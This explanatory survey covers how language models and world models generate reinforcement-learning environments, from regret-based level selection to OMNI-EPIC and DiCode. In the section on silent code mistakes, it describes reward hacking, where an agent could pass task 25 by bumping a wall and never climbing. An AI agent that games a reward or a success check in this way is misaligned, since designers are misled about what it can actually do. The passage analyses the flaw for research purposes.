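# Language models and world models as generators of training and test environments for agents

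## What does a hand-parameterised level space leave out?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. The environment is a simulated world, such as a maze, a racing game, or a physics simulator containing a robot. It has a starting state, rules for how that state changes, a reward, and conditions that end the attempt. For most of the field's history, people wrote these worlds by hand and got variety by letting a computer change a few settings, such as where the walls stand or how the track bends. Two newer approaches don't need a list of settings. Large language models can write an environment's code outright, and neural networks called world models can replace the coded simulator by learning to predict what follows each of an agent's actions.

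Language models and world models can both produce environments that no list of settings describes, but they may not find weaknesses in agents that a good search through a hand-parameterised level space would miss. Judging whether they do requires knowing which environments that space contains.

### How a parameter becomes a level

An agent chooses its actions from what it observes, using a rule called a policy, which is now usually a trained neural network. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent seldom observes everything. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, gives the example of a self-driving car, which has cameras and sensors but no live view of the whole city. The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the partially observable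 Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states, actions and observations, the transition function that moves the world from one state to the next, the reward function, and γ.

A POMDP describes one world. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of worlds with an underspecified POMDP, which adds a set Θ of free parameters. Choosing one value θ from Θ gives an ordinary POMDP, called a level. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares the underspecified POMDP to a level editor. In a maze, θ might list the position of every wall, and Θ, the level space, would contain every list the designer allows. Unsupervised environment design (UED) is the problem of choosing levels from Θ automatically, in response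 to how the agent is doing.

Most of the methods choose by regret, the gap between the best return anyone could get on a level and the return this agent gets. Write U(π, θ) for the return that policy π can expect on level θ. Then

regret(π, θ) = max U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. Regret is zero on a level that the agent already plays perfectly, and zero again on a level that nobody can solve. It is large where a good player would succeed and this agent fails.

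The best policy for a newly generated level is unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimate how far an agent's return falls short of the best possible. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains this agent, called the student, along with a second agent, called the antagonist, and a generator that builds the levels. Both agents play each level several times, and the estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the student's mean return. If the antagonist's returns over three attempts are 0, 0.7 and 0.8 and the student's are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which the generator receives as its reward. If a maze's goal is walled in, both agents score zero, so the generator's reward is also zero.

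The reward also depends on speed. In Minigrid, the usual maze benchmark, an agent that reaches the goal gets 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so an antagonist that needs a tenth of the allowed steps gets 0.91 and one that needs half of them gets 0.55. The generator therefore does best with the easiest maze that the student still fails, and it has to build harder ones as the student improves.

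Dennis and colleagues also proved a guarantee about the student's performance, but it covers only levels in Θ. Suppose training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone, and the antagonist and generator together play the best possible response to the student. The student's largest regret over Θ is then as small as any policy could make it. If, in addition, every success earns a clearly higher reward than every failure and a single policy can solve every solvable level in Θ, the student solves them all.

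### The classical methods, up to 2024

Domain randomisation, the oldest method in the family, draws θ at random for each episode, without regard to the agent. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, 2019) evolves terrains for a two-dimensional walker together with a population of agents that learn to cross them. It measures a terrain's novelty by the distance between its parameter vector and those of earlier terrains.

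Prioritised level replay (2021) samples random levels instead of training a generator as PAIRED does, stores those with the highest estimated regret in a buffer, and replays them repeatedly. ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edits that score well, so complexity can build up over time. It trains a single agent, whereas POET needs a population.

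Prioritised replay and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the student's own record, and the estimates are poor. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) compared the two most common estimates with the agent's actual success rate on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task, spread evenly from never solved to always solved. Neither estimate picked out the levels that the agent solved only sometimes. One rose slightly with the success rate, and the other was so noisy that it gave priority to levels the agent had already mastered.

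They proposed scoring levels by learnability instead, defined as p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. The score peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.9. It can be read as the chance of success multiplied by the room left for improvement.

These tools are still in use. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes θ to be a driving scenario and uses both regret and learnability as scores. *SPADE* (2026) is guided by a form of regret, even though it generates executable environments rather than picking from a fixed pool.

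### A million mazes and one set of rules

Take a maze small enough to count. A 5×5 grid holds three walls, a start and a goal. The walls can occupy C(25,3) = 2,300 different sets of squares, which leaves 22 squares for the start and then 21 for the goal:

2,300 × 22 × 21 = 1,062,600 levels.

Treating rotations and mirror images as the same maze reduces the number to 133,135. If the agent moves in four directions, 5,296 of the million, about half a per cent, have no solution because walls seal off a corner or part of the edge. The rest are solvable, but none has moving walls, doors that need keys, or rewards for anything except reaching the goal. An agent could satisfy the guarantee above perfectly on this space and still fail to pick up a key in an environment that required one.

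Larger benchmarks have the same limitation. Mediratta and colleagues count more than 169 parameters in the standard maze, and the car-racing benchmark describes each track by 12 control points. Those points can produce many different bends, but they can't put ice on the track.

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is the most instructive real case because it is so rich. It is a survival game that combines elements of Minecraft and the dungeon game NetHack, with nine procedurally generated floors, 19 kinds of creature and 65 achievements that give reward. Each random seed gives a new world. When Matthews and colleagues ran UED methods on it, a level θ was the set of angles fed to Perlin noise, the algorithm that generates the terrain. In other variants, they edited levels by swapping tiles.

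Changing the seed changes the terrain but not the rules. On every seed, zombies stay on the surface, and the fire elementals on a lower floor can be defeated only with magic or an enchanted sword. Matthews and colleagues built in one exception by shuffling the effects of the coloured potions every episode, so an agent has to drink one to find out what it does. An agent can memorise almost everything else about how the world works, and one that has done so may score as well on every seed as an agent that could cope with unfamiliar rules.

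Selecting levels more cleverly within that space helped only a little. After a billion steps of training, prioritised replay performed best, but plain domain randomisation did about as well as most of the other methods. Matthews and colleagues attribute this partly to their test levels, which came from the same generator as the training levels. Unsupervised environment design (UED) usually shows its advantage on levels unlike those in training.

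The formalism does not require any of these omissions. In the 2020 definition, θ enters the transition function and may take a new value at every time step, so a level could include a moving wall. Dennis and colleagues varied θ this way in an experiment where it was a set of extra torques on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Mediratta and colleagues also write the reward as a function of θ, and Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, let the starting state, the transitions and the reward all depend on the level.

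The restriction comes from the designers' choice of Θ. Mitsides and colleagues describe earlier work in which a level was typically a random seed that fixed one static layout under unchanging rules. It makes sense to keep Θ this narrow, partly because somebody has to write code for each new setting, and partly because a search that makes small edits works best where a small change in θ makes a small change in difficulty.

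One can widen Θ by hand. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) varied the agent's instructions along with the maze, so a level might ask the agent to go to a ball and then to a red square. One can also go further and let θ be the text of a program. The space of programs is still a level space, but an enormous one. There are about 10^1978 strings of a thousand printable characters, and nearly all of them fail to run.

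Nobody can sample such a space evenly, or would want to, so a generator has to strongly favour programs that run and are worth playing. In OMNI-EPIC and DiCode, that generator is a language model. OMNI-EPIC invents tasks and writes their environments as code, while DiCode, by Mitsides and colleagues, writes new levels for Craftax. Programs that the model tends not to write are then missing in practice, even though the space contains them.

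### Three senses of coverage

"Coverage" can mean at least three things here, and they are easy to confuse. The *expressible set* is every level a generator could produce. The *sampled set* is the levels it does produce within a given budget. *Failure coverage* is the share of an agent's distinct kinds of failure that a set of tests exposes.

A search can only sample levels that the parameters can express, so it will never find a failure that none of those levels can provoke. This is a good argument for larger spaces, but enlarging the space only raises the limit on what the search could find, without guaranteeing that it will find more failures.

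Suppose an agent has four kinds of failure: it gets stuck in dead ends, overlooks goals in corners, never picks up keys, and walks into moving walls. Tests from the 5×5 space can expose at most the first two, because the space has no keys or moving walls. Adding one key and one locked door, which can be placed in 20 × 19 = 380 ways, increases the number of expressible levels to about 404 million and raises the maximum number of failures the tests can expose to three. But four blocked squares rarely separate the start from the goal, so the agent needs the key in fewer than one in a hundred of the new levels. In most of the others, the door acts as a fourth wall. A test suite of 100 random levels therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no level that requires the key, in which case its failure coverage is no higher than before.

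Even a large random test set can miss rare features. Rutherford and colleagues test agents on 10,000 random solvable levels and report the success rate on the worst few per cent, which is a much harder test than the usual handful of hand-drawn mazes. A feature that appears in one of every 100,000 levels would still be absent from about 90% of test sets that size.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this experiment at full size in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They added a key and a locked door to the 13×13 maze, trained agents with different UED methods, and tested them on eight hand-designed levels that require the key.

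| How the method chose training levels | Mean solve rate |
|---|---|
| Prioritised replay, older regret estimate (positive value loss) | 0.03 |
| Trained generator that builds the whole level in advance | 0.08 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 |
| Prioritised replay, new regret estimate | 0.84 |
| Trained generator that builds the level as the agent explores, new regret estimate | 0.93 |

The level space is the same in every row. The two replay methods draw their candidates from the same random sampler and differ only in the score used to choose which levels to keep. Changing that score raised the solve rate from 0.03 to 0.84. With the older estimate, replay did far worse than no selection at all. Solve rates after training are only indirect evidence of which levels each method supplied, but I would struggle to explain such a wide gap by anything other than the levels.

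PAIRED failed on these levels because its generator earns a reward only where the antagonist succeeds, and the antagonist has trained on the same levels as the student. If neither has learned to use a key, both fail wherever a key is necessary, so the estimated regret is zero and the generator gets no reward for building such a level. Trained generators also tend to produce similar levels. Mediratta and colleagues found that PAIRED's generator often settles on a narrow set of designs, and they had to add an explicit bonus for randomness to keep it exploring.

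A wider space can even make the sampled levels less useful. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues drew instructions and mazes independently, most pairs were impossible, such as an instruction to open a red door in a maze with no doors. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing. Methods that searched for high-regret pairs did much better on the same space.

A varied set of sampled environments also does not guarantee varied failures. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025) argue in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* that distance between parameters is a poor measure of novelty, because what matters is whether the agent encounters unfamiliar situations and acts in unfamiliar ways. Moving a wall in a corner that the agent never visits changes θ but not the agent's experience. Similarly, two environments written as programs can share almost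 no code and still make the agent fail in the same way.

A small space can still reveal a good deal if it is searched well. Samvelyan describes MADRID, a method that looks for weaknesses in trained agents. It was tested on TiZero, a football-playing system whose developers had described it as mastering the full eleven-a-side game. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and, for each cell and each of several reference policies, keeps the starting situation in which TiZero has the highest estimated regret. Because every cell keeps its own entry, the search cannot concentrate entirely on one weakness. It found a range of tactical errors, including offsides, without changing the rules of football. A generator that writes programs therefore has to outperform a search like this one, which is a much stronger baseline than random sampling.

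## How does a language model invent a task and write its environment?

Systems that use a language model to produce levels differ most in how much of each level the model writes. The rest stays the same in every level. In some systems, the model fills in fields that a programmer defined beforehand, while in others it writes a whole program, including the reward.

### From a list of settings to a whole world

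*EnvGen* (Zala, Cho and colleagues, 2024) gives the model the least to write. It mainly uses Crafter, the two-dimensional survival game on which Craftax is based, where an agent can earn 22 achievements. GPT-4 receives a list of objectives, rules and adjustable settings, and a blank template in JSON, a text format for structured data. It fills in the terrain, the agent's starting items, and the chance of finding particular objects. The simulator and the achievements stay fixed, so the language model is picking θ in an ordinary hand-parameterised level space.

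The choice of θ depends on how well the agent is doing. In each cycle, GPT-4 writes four environments, and a small agent trains in them for 120,000 steps and then in the ordinary game for another 120,000. Zala and colleagues measure the agent's success rate on every achievement in the ordinary game and include the results in GPT-4's next prompt, for instance 38% for collecting coal and 10% for defeating a skeleton.

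After four cycles and another million steps of ordinary play, the agent scored 32.2% on a kind of average success rate across achievements. The same agent scored 26.4% when it spent the same number of steps in the ordinary game alone. An agent that kept the first set of generated environments throughout scored 29.9%, so more than half of the gain came without any feedback.

*LLM-POET* (Aki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to generate terrain. It is a version of POET, the 2019 method that evolves terrains and walkers together. The model is GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on hand-made terrains with captions. Given a request such as "environment with many holes", it produces a grid of characters, with H for a rigid block, S for a soft one and a dash for empty space. To get a new terrain, the system either reuses an old caption or has a model rewrite it. The simulator, which is built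 for soft robots, and the score, which is the distance travelled, stay fixed.

Aki and colleagues compared their model with the small pattern-drawing network that an improved version of POET uses. The two produced almost the same number of environments, 97 and 95. To compare how useful these environments were, the researchers measured how much better agents did when they could move between terrains than when they trained on only one. The advantage was 1.11 with the language model and 0.83 with the pattern-drawing network, but each figure has an uncertainty of 0.42, so the 34% difference is too small to conclude that the language model helped.

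*Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang et al., 2024) uses GPT-4o to write terrain as a Python function. The function returns a grid of ground heights and eight goal points that a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, has to reach. Because the function can contain loops and random draws, it describes a family of obstacle courses. People supply the robot, the physics and the reward, and a simple check discards courses that are obviously impossible.

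Eight policies train in parallel, each on its own courses. GPT-4o then receives the courses that trained the best policy, along with statistics such as the policy's success rate, and writes variations on those courses. Five rounds took about a day on eight GPUs and cost around $15 in API fees. On 20 unseen types of simulated course, the final policy reached nearly two more goals on average than a policy trained on human-designed courses. The real robot jumped gaps of up to 75 cm and climbed boxes more than 50 cm high. Policies did worse if they trained only on GPT-4o's first batch of courses, or on courses it varied without information about performance.

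Liang and colleagues also tried placing ramps and boxes at random, and the robot's test performance did not improve. Random placement is domain randomisation, the weakest way to use a hand-parameterised space. They did not search over the same ramps and boxes using regret or learnability, so their results don't show that terrain written as code beats terrain described by parameters.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves far more to the language model, which invents the task and writes the objects, their movements, the starting state, the reward, the ending conditions and the success check. People still choose the physics engine, the robot, its sensors and the learning algorithm. This freedom lets the system propose tasks indefinitely, but each one takes about an hour of training, so the system needs a way to choose which tasks are worth training on.

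### Why let a model judge what is interesting?

OMNI-EPIC takes its approach from an earlier system, OMNI ("open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness"). *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) starts from a problem with choosing tasks by difficulty. After a curriculum discards everything too easy or too hard, it still has endless tasks that an agent could learn but nobody would want it to. The paper's example is an agent that forever rearranges silverware into slightly different patterns.

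Researchers had tried to rule out such tasks with formulas for novelty or diversity. Zhang and colleagues distrust all such formulas because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For instance, a search rewarded for novelty can produce many results that look different but are all trivial. They also object to regret because, on levels where luck matters a lot, the best return can be far above the average return even if the agent has nothing left to learn. A method that seeks high regret may therefore favour levels that are merely random.

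OMNI uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, since people have written so much about what they find interesting or boring. It first looks for tasks on which the agent's performance is changing. For each task, it keeps a moving average of the success rate and a second, slower average made by smoothing the first. It adjusts both to give more weight to hard tasks, then compares them. A large difference in either direction means that the agent is learning or forgetting the task, so OMNI samples it more often. OMNI also gives the language model a list of the tasks the agent can already do, and the model labels the others interesting or boring. OMNI then multiplies the sampling weight of the boring tasks by 0.001.

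Zhang and colleagues tested this in three simulators. In Crafter, they mixed 15 worthwhile tasks with 1,023 impossible ones and 90 boring ones, such as collecting a specific number of pieces of wood. The second simulator, BabyAI, is a grid world where the agent follows written instructions. The third, AI2-THOR, provided a realistic simulated kitchen, where GPT-4 also proposed the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

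| How the method chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, worthwhile tasks | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and interestingness (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues decided in advance that a boring task was a numerical repeat of a worthwhile one. The model was good at spotting these repeats, and agents did nearly as well with its labels as with perfect ones. This doesn't show that the model can recognise worthwhile tasks in general.

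A filter like this may also discard tasks that would reveal an agent's weaknesses. An agent might reliably collect two pieces of wood but lose track when collecting nine, and only a "boring" task would show this. MADRID, the search described above, found tactical errors in the football system TiZero largely by moving the ball and the players around. Faldor and colleagues use similar changes, kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions, as an example of a task that isn't meaningful.

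### How one task passes through OMNI-EPIC

OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks, each stored as a description in English and the code for its environment. It starts with three human-written descriptions: cross a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps, climb some stairs, and kick a ball into a goal. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe most fully, the system soon added "cross a bridge with moving segments", which they call task 1.

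The system picks a random task from the archive and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, up to five that the agent has learned and up to five that it has failed. To measure similarity, it converts each task's description and code into a vector, using a model trained to give similar texts similar vectors. Claude 3 Opus receives the retrieved tasks and a description of the robot, and proposes a new task that should be both interesting and within the agent's reach.

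Task 1 has two platforms 20 metres apart, joined by five segments that move up and down. Each rises and falls by a metre every two seconds, 0.4 seconds out of step with the one before. The height of segment i at time t, counting from zero, is

zᵢ(t) = sin(π(t + 0.4i)) metres.

Neighbouring segments can therefore differ in height by up to 2 sin 36°, or about 1.18 metres. They are level with each other once a second, so the robot has to time its crossing.

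A second call to Claude 3 Opus turns the description into a Python program with a few standard functions. `reset` puts the robot on the first platform. `step` advances the physics and moves each segment to its new height. `reward` scores the robot for staying on the bridge and getting closer to the far side, and `terminated` ends the attempt if the robot falls.

The description contains a small mistake. It calls for five three-metre segments, 15 metres in all, but the space between the platforms is 17 metres. The code instead divides the space into five equal segments of 3.4 metres.

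If the program crashes, the error message goes back to the model, which tries to fix the code. After five failed attempts, the system drops the task and proposes another.

The model that proposed the task received only a handful of earlier tasks, so it may have repeated one already in the archive. GPT-4o therefore compares the finished task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether the new task is interesting. Under the prompt, a task can count as interesting for any of several reasons, including being new, surprising, useful or fun to watch. Faldor and colleagues compare this step to a researcher checking the literature after having an idea.

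**Training.** The robot is a model of R2D2 from *Star Wars* with six actions: do nothing, go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right and jump. It receives 64×64-pixel images and the positions and speeds of its joints. It learns with DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that builds a predictive model of the environment and trains the policy inside it. Training lasts two million steps. Each task has its own policy, which starts as a copy of the policy for the most similar task already learned.

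The model also writes a function, `get_success`, that checks whether the robot has completed the task. This function is separate from the reward because a reward that helps an agent learn is often a poor test of whether it has succeeded. For example, if the task is to run forward, the reward might depend on the robot's speed at every step, while `get_success` only checks whether the robot has passed a certain point.

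If the robot fails the check, the model may change the reward or simplify the world, and the robot trains again. The experiments allowed one such revision. A task that the robot still can't do goes into the archive as a failure.

The robot learned task 1, which then helped to produce task 4, a bridge with both moving segments and gaps. The robot learned task 4 too, starting from a copy of its policy for task 1. Failures also shaped later proposals. The robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, and later tasks with platforms didn't involve pushing anything. After it failed an obstacle course, the model proposed one with fewer obstacles.

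### Mistakes that do not crash the program

The repair step catches only errors that stop the code from running. In Task 4, for example, the six segments and five gaps need 23 metres, but the platforms are only 22 metres apart. The last segment therefore passes through the edge of the far platform as it moves, yet the program runs without an error.

The ending condition may also be wrong. The attempt ends if the robot's body drops below the middle of the starting platform, but the surface of each segment dips 75 cm below that height. Depending on the robot's height, the code may register a fall while the robot is riding a segment down.

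The description of task 4 counts reaching the far platform as success, but the success check in the code is stricter. The platform is three metres across, and the robot passes only if it is within a horizontal distance of 25 cm from the centre. A robot that crossed the bridge and stopped near the platform's edge would fail.

Task 25 has a more serious error. The robot is supposed to push a box against a two-metre wall, climb onto the box, and jump onto the wall. The success check passes if the robot touches the wall anywhere, so the robot can succeed by driving around the box and bumping into the wall. The reward has the same flaw. It gives ten points for each new contact with the wall and five for each new contact with the box, whether or not the robot has climbed anything.

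Faldor and colleagues say the success check is less vulnerable to reward hacking, where an agent earns reward without doing what its designers wanted, because the agent doesn't train on the check. This separation helps, but it gives little protection if the same model writes both the reward function and the check and makes the same mistake in each.

Checks can also be too strict. In task 5, where the robot has to kick a ball into a moving goal, the code counts the ball as in the goal only while its centre is within 10 cm of the goal line. A ball that has rolled a metre past the line doesn't count.

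Faldor and colleagues tested the checks by showing 50 people videos of the robot and asking whether it had completed each task. The viewers' answers matched the check's result 72.7% of the time. At that rate, viewers would dispute about six results in a run with 22 trained tasks. The figure is also hard to interpret without separate rates for false passes and false failures. In the run described above, the robot passed the check on 16 of 22 tasks, so a person who answered "yes" to every video would have agreed with the check just as often.

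Faldor and colleagues hoped to use a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to judge success from snapshots, but in early tests the models available in 2024 weren't accurate enough. Such a judge would help most with tasks whose success is hard to define in code, such as arranging boxes to look like an elephant.

### What the experiments found

Faldor and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment, because training an agent on every task took a lot of computation. In the longer kind, they ran the loop for 200 iterations without training an agent and assumed that the robot would learn every task. The proposed tasks included kicking balls, delivering objects and crossing difficult ground. Many involved moving platforms, buttons or levers, although none of the three starting tasks did. Some of these ideas came from the prompts, whose hand-written code examples include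 a boat that moves when the robot presses a button and a door that opens with a lever.

Some of the tasks that the model proposes during the long run are beyond the robot's abilities. The task prompt states that the robot can't grab, carry or stack objects and instructs the model not to propose tasks that require these actions, but several proposals require them anyway. One sends the robot to fetch a ball that is too heavy to push all the way back. Another has it clear tables in a busy restaurant without breaking any dishes.

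The code can also implement a different task from the one in the text. In "Construction Site Cleanup", the robot is supposed to pick up bricks, metal and wood and put them in the correct bins. In the code, touching a piece of debris counts as picking it up. The bins are solid blocks, and a piece of debris counts as delivered when it touches the right one. The excavator, which should swing its arm back and forth, is a ball moving in a circle. Someone who read only the task descriptions would overestimate how varied the environments are.

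Faldor and colleagues ran five shorter experiments, which included training. All five began with the same three tasks, but the tasks generated from them diverged. In the run they describe most fully, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected 1 as uninteresting. That was somewhat better than usual, since the median share of tasks learned was 63.2% when they repeated the process five times with 25 tasks each. The median fell to 36.8% when they trained a new policy from scratch on the same tasks. This suggests that skills carried over from one task to the next, although the confidence intervals overlap.

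They also changed the prompt to see which parts mattered, showing one run of each version. When the examples were chosen at random from the archive instead of by similarity, the robot learned only 5 tasks. When the prompt included no failed tasks, the model kept proposing similar tasks, and the robot learned 7. When the prompt asked for interesting tasks but didn't say they should be learnable, the robot learned none. That version also asked for rich environments with many objects, which probably made the tasks even harder.

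Two measures compare the full system with two weakened versions. One had no archive, and the other, called "Learning Progress Only", had no requests for interesting tasks and no second judgment.

The first measure of task diversity is cell coverage. Faldor and colleagues converted each task's description and code into a vector, reduced the vectors to two dimensions, and divided the resulting map into a 50×50 grid. They counted the tasks as more diverse when more squares contained at least one task. The full system covered more squares than either weakened version in the long experiments without training, but the differences were not always statistically significant in the shorter experiments with training.

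Even the result from the long experiments, which Faldor and colleagues report as significant at the 5% level, is weaker than it sounds because they ran each version only three times. If two versions were equally good, all three runs of the first would still beat all three runs of the second 5% of the time, so an exact test can't give a p-value below 5%. The score also compares only the texts of the tasks, not the skills they require.

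The second measure, ANNECS-OMNI, extends an older one, ANNECS ("Accumulated Number of Novel Environments Created and Solved"). ANNECS counts the environments that were neither too easy nor too hard when the system created them and that the system eventually solved. ANNECS-OMNI counts only those whose tasks a language model also rates as interesting compared with the tasks already solved. Over five runs with training, the full system scored significantly higher than both weakened versions, and its count was still rising when the runs ended.

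The full system also won on the original ANNECS count, which ignores whether a task is interesting. Its lead therefore isn't just the circular result of prompting OMNI-EPIC for interesting tasks and then rewarding it for them. Its two scores were identical because the judge rated every task the system had learned as interesting. A more important weakness is that both counts rely on the success checks, so if a robot passes task 25 by bumping into the wall, the task still counts as solved.

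### Could it create any task?

Faldor and colleagues say that OMNI-EPIC could in principle create any task that a computer can simulate. Python is Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation, so a system that writes Python could create every computable environment. The goal comes from Jeff Clune, a co-author of both OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, who in 2019 called a search space "Darwin complete" if it contains every possible learning environment. *SIMA 2* (2025) recounts that Clune also suggested an alternative to code, in which a neural network could serve as a universal world model.

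A Turing-complete programming language can express any computable environment, but the tasks that a model actually generates depend on its biases, the examples in its prompt, and how many tasks it is practical to train on. The longest experiment ran for 200 iterations.

Faldor and colleagues' system also has a much smaller expressible set. Every environment runs in one physics engine, PyBullet, and the prompt forbids the model to change the program's import statements, which determine the libraries it can use. The prompt also forbids mazes, the standard test for the classical methods. Almost all the experiments use the same robot, R2D2, with the same six actions. They also trained a four-legged robot called Ant on some generated tasks, which shows that the method isn't tied to R2D2.

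The paper acknowledges that the current system isn't Darwin complete, mainly because of its simulator, and proposes letting the model download, modify or write simulators itself. That would remove the limit on physics, but it would also allow more errors like those in tasks 4 and 25. A model that writes its own physics engine can get gravity wrong, and a robot trained there could do badly or well for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

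The results also do not show that training on such varied tasks produces a more capable agent. Each policy learned a single task, and Faldor and colleagues say they provide no evidence of generalisation. They expect one agent could learn from all the environments, but they lacked the computing power to try.

OMNI-EPIC was also not designed to find failures, and would need substantial changes to do so. It records a failure when the robot can't learn a task within two million steps, even after a revision, whereas a tester would take a finished policy and look for situations where it fails. A recorded failure may also mean that the task was impossible or the success check was wrong, and the system doesn't estimate what a better agent could have achieved. Most importantly, the loop responds to failure by moving towards easier tasks. When the robot couldn't push a box across a moving platform,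 OMNI-EPIC stopped combining pushing with a moving platform. A tester would have wanted several more tasks like it, to find out whether the problem was the pushing, the movement or the combination.

### What has followed

Later systems have mostly kept the idea of writing environments as code but changed other parts of the method. DiCode is the most similar to OMNI-EPIC and shares two of its authors. Mitsides and colleagues argue that earlier systems tended to discover isolated behaviours, so DiCode uses generated code to build a steady progression within a single game. COvolve instead asks for environments in which the agent fails.

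Other systems use different engines. *Octax* (2025) includes a pipeline in which a model writes complete games for CHIP-8, a simple virtual machine from the 1970s. The model corrects the errors a compiler reports until the code works, then receives that game along with a description of a harder one. Each game has new rules, but the same emulator runs them all. *PlayTrain* (2026) trains agents on JavaScript games written by a model, and *SimWorld Studio* (2026) uses a coding agent to build environments for agents with simulated bodies.

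Other systems make the generator respond more closely to the agent. OMNI-EPIC does not train its language models during a run and changes only their prompts. *GenEnv* (2025), which produces tasks for language-model agents, trains the generator as well as the agent, rewarding the generator when its tasks fall within a target range of difficulty for the agent. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) applies a related idea to navigation, generating environments to suit the particular policy that will train in them.

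## Do agents learn more from model-written levels?

OMNI-EPIC trained a separate policy for each task, so it couldn't show whether model-written levels make a single agent more capable. Mitsides and colleagues built DiCode ("Dreaming in Code") to test this. DiCode trains one agent on levels written by a language model, then tests it on Craftax itself, in 1,024 worlds it has never seen. The agent learns more than it would from ordinary play. However, a system with hand-written rules and no language model achieves about two-thirds of the same improvement, so it is hard to say how much the language model contributes.

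### How DiCode writes a level

DiCode starts from four hand-written levels: collecting coal, fighting a zombie, making a wooden pickaxe, and finding food, water and rest. Every later level is a variation on an earlier one, called its parent.

A level can become a parent if the agent solves it in at least half of its attempts but solves each existing child less than a quarter of the time. DiCode therefore keeps using a level as a parent until the agent makes enough progress on one of its children. It picks among eligible parents in proportion to learnability, which favours those the agent solves about half the time.

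The language model, Qwen3-235B, then describes a new level in English. Its prompt contains the rules of Craftax, the parent's description, and the agent's success rates on the parent and on every achievement in the real game. The model can make the level easier, reduce its goal to a prerequisite, add one new requirement, or change the layout in case the agent has memorised it. The model is instructed to make one main change at a time.

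A second call turns the description into a Python program. The program can use 15 functions to set up the world, for instance to place blocks and creatures or fill the agent's inventory. It can also change 12 numbers in the rules, such as how hard enemies hit and how quickly the agent gets hungry. The goal is a list of Craftax achievements. The model can't change the rest of the engine. The example in the prompt is that it can't rewrite the code to make zombies fly.

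DiCode runs each program briefly and discards any that crash, which leaves about 60%. Mitsides and colleagues found that having the model repair the rest took more computation than it was worth, so DiCode requests 12 programs whenever it needs 10 and fills any gaps with old levels.

Mitsides and colleagues print the code for four levels. Level 112 gives the agent three iron, three coal and a stone pickaxe, supplies a crafting table and a furnace, and opens the ladder to the dungeon. The agent only has to make iron armour and climb down. Its child, level 143, removes the iron, coal, table and furnace, so the agent has to find the materials and build the table and furnace itself. Level 287 also keeps the ladder shut until the agent has killed eight monsters.

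Level 532 starts the agent in the dungeon, with two gnome warriors and an archer on the floor below. According to its description, the agent must make an iron sword before facing them, but the goal in the code requires only entering the gnomes' floor and defeating a warrior, so an agent could succeed with the stone sword it already has. OMNI-EPIC's programs also failed to match their descriptions in places, but the mismatch does less harm here because the engine itself records whether the agent has defeated a gnome.

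None of the four programs contains a loop or a condition. They specify what the agent carries, where things are placed, a few rule settings and a goal, all of which could be set with a long enough list of parameters. DiCode's level space is far larger than a set of terrain seeds, but these levels don't need the full power of a programming language.

**The goal bonus.** Generated levels keep Craftax's normal rewards, which include points for easy things like collecting wood and eating. Without an extra incentive, agents collected those points and ignored the goal. A low success rate could then mean that a level was too hard or that the agent wasn't trying, and the language model had no way to tell which. DiCode therefore ends the level when the agent completes the goal, and pays a bonus of

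B = max(d, 2R),

where R is the agent's average return in the real game during the previous cycle and d is a fixed minimum. An agent that averages 20 points in the real game earns at least 40 for completing a goal. The bonus grows as the agent improves, so easy points never become the better option. The agent's input also includes the level's goal, and it earns nothing for achievements that its starting state already covers.

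DiCode devotes 20% of each training update to the real game. This keeps the agent from adapting only to generated levels, and it supplies the success rates for the next prompt. In every second round, ten new levels take up 53% of the training and five old ones take up 27%. In the other rounds, old levels take up all of the remaining 80%. DiCode chooses the old levels by prioritised level replay, using learnability as the score.

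### What the agent learned

Mitsides and colleagues compared DiCode with domain randomisation, prioritised level replay, sampling by learnability, and plain training on fresh Craftax worlds. Every method trained the same kind of agent on two billion steps of experience. Over eight runs, DiCode's agents reached a mean return of 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the best baseline.

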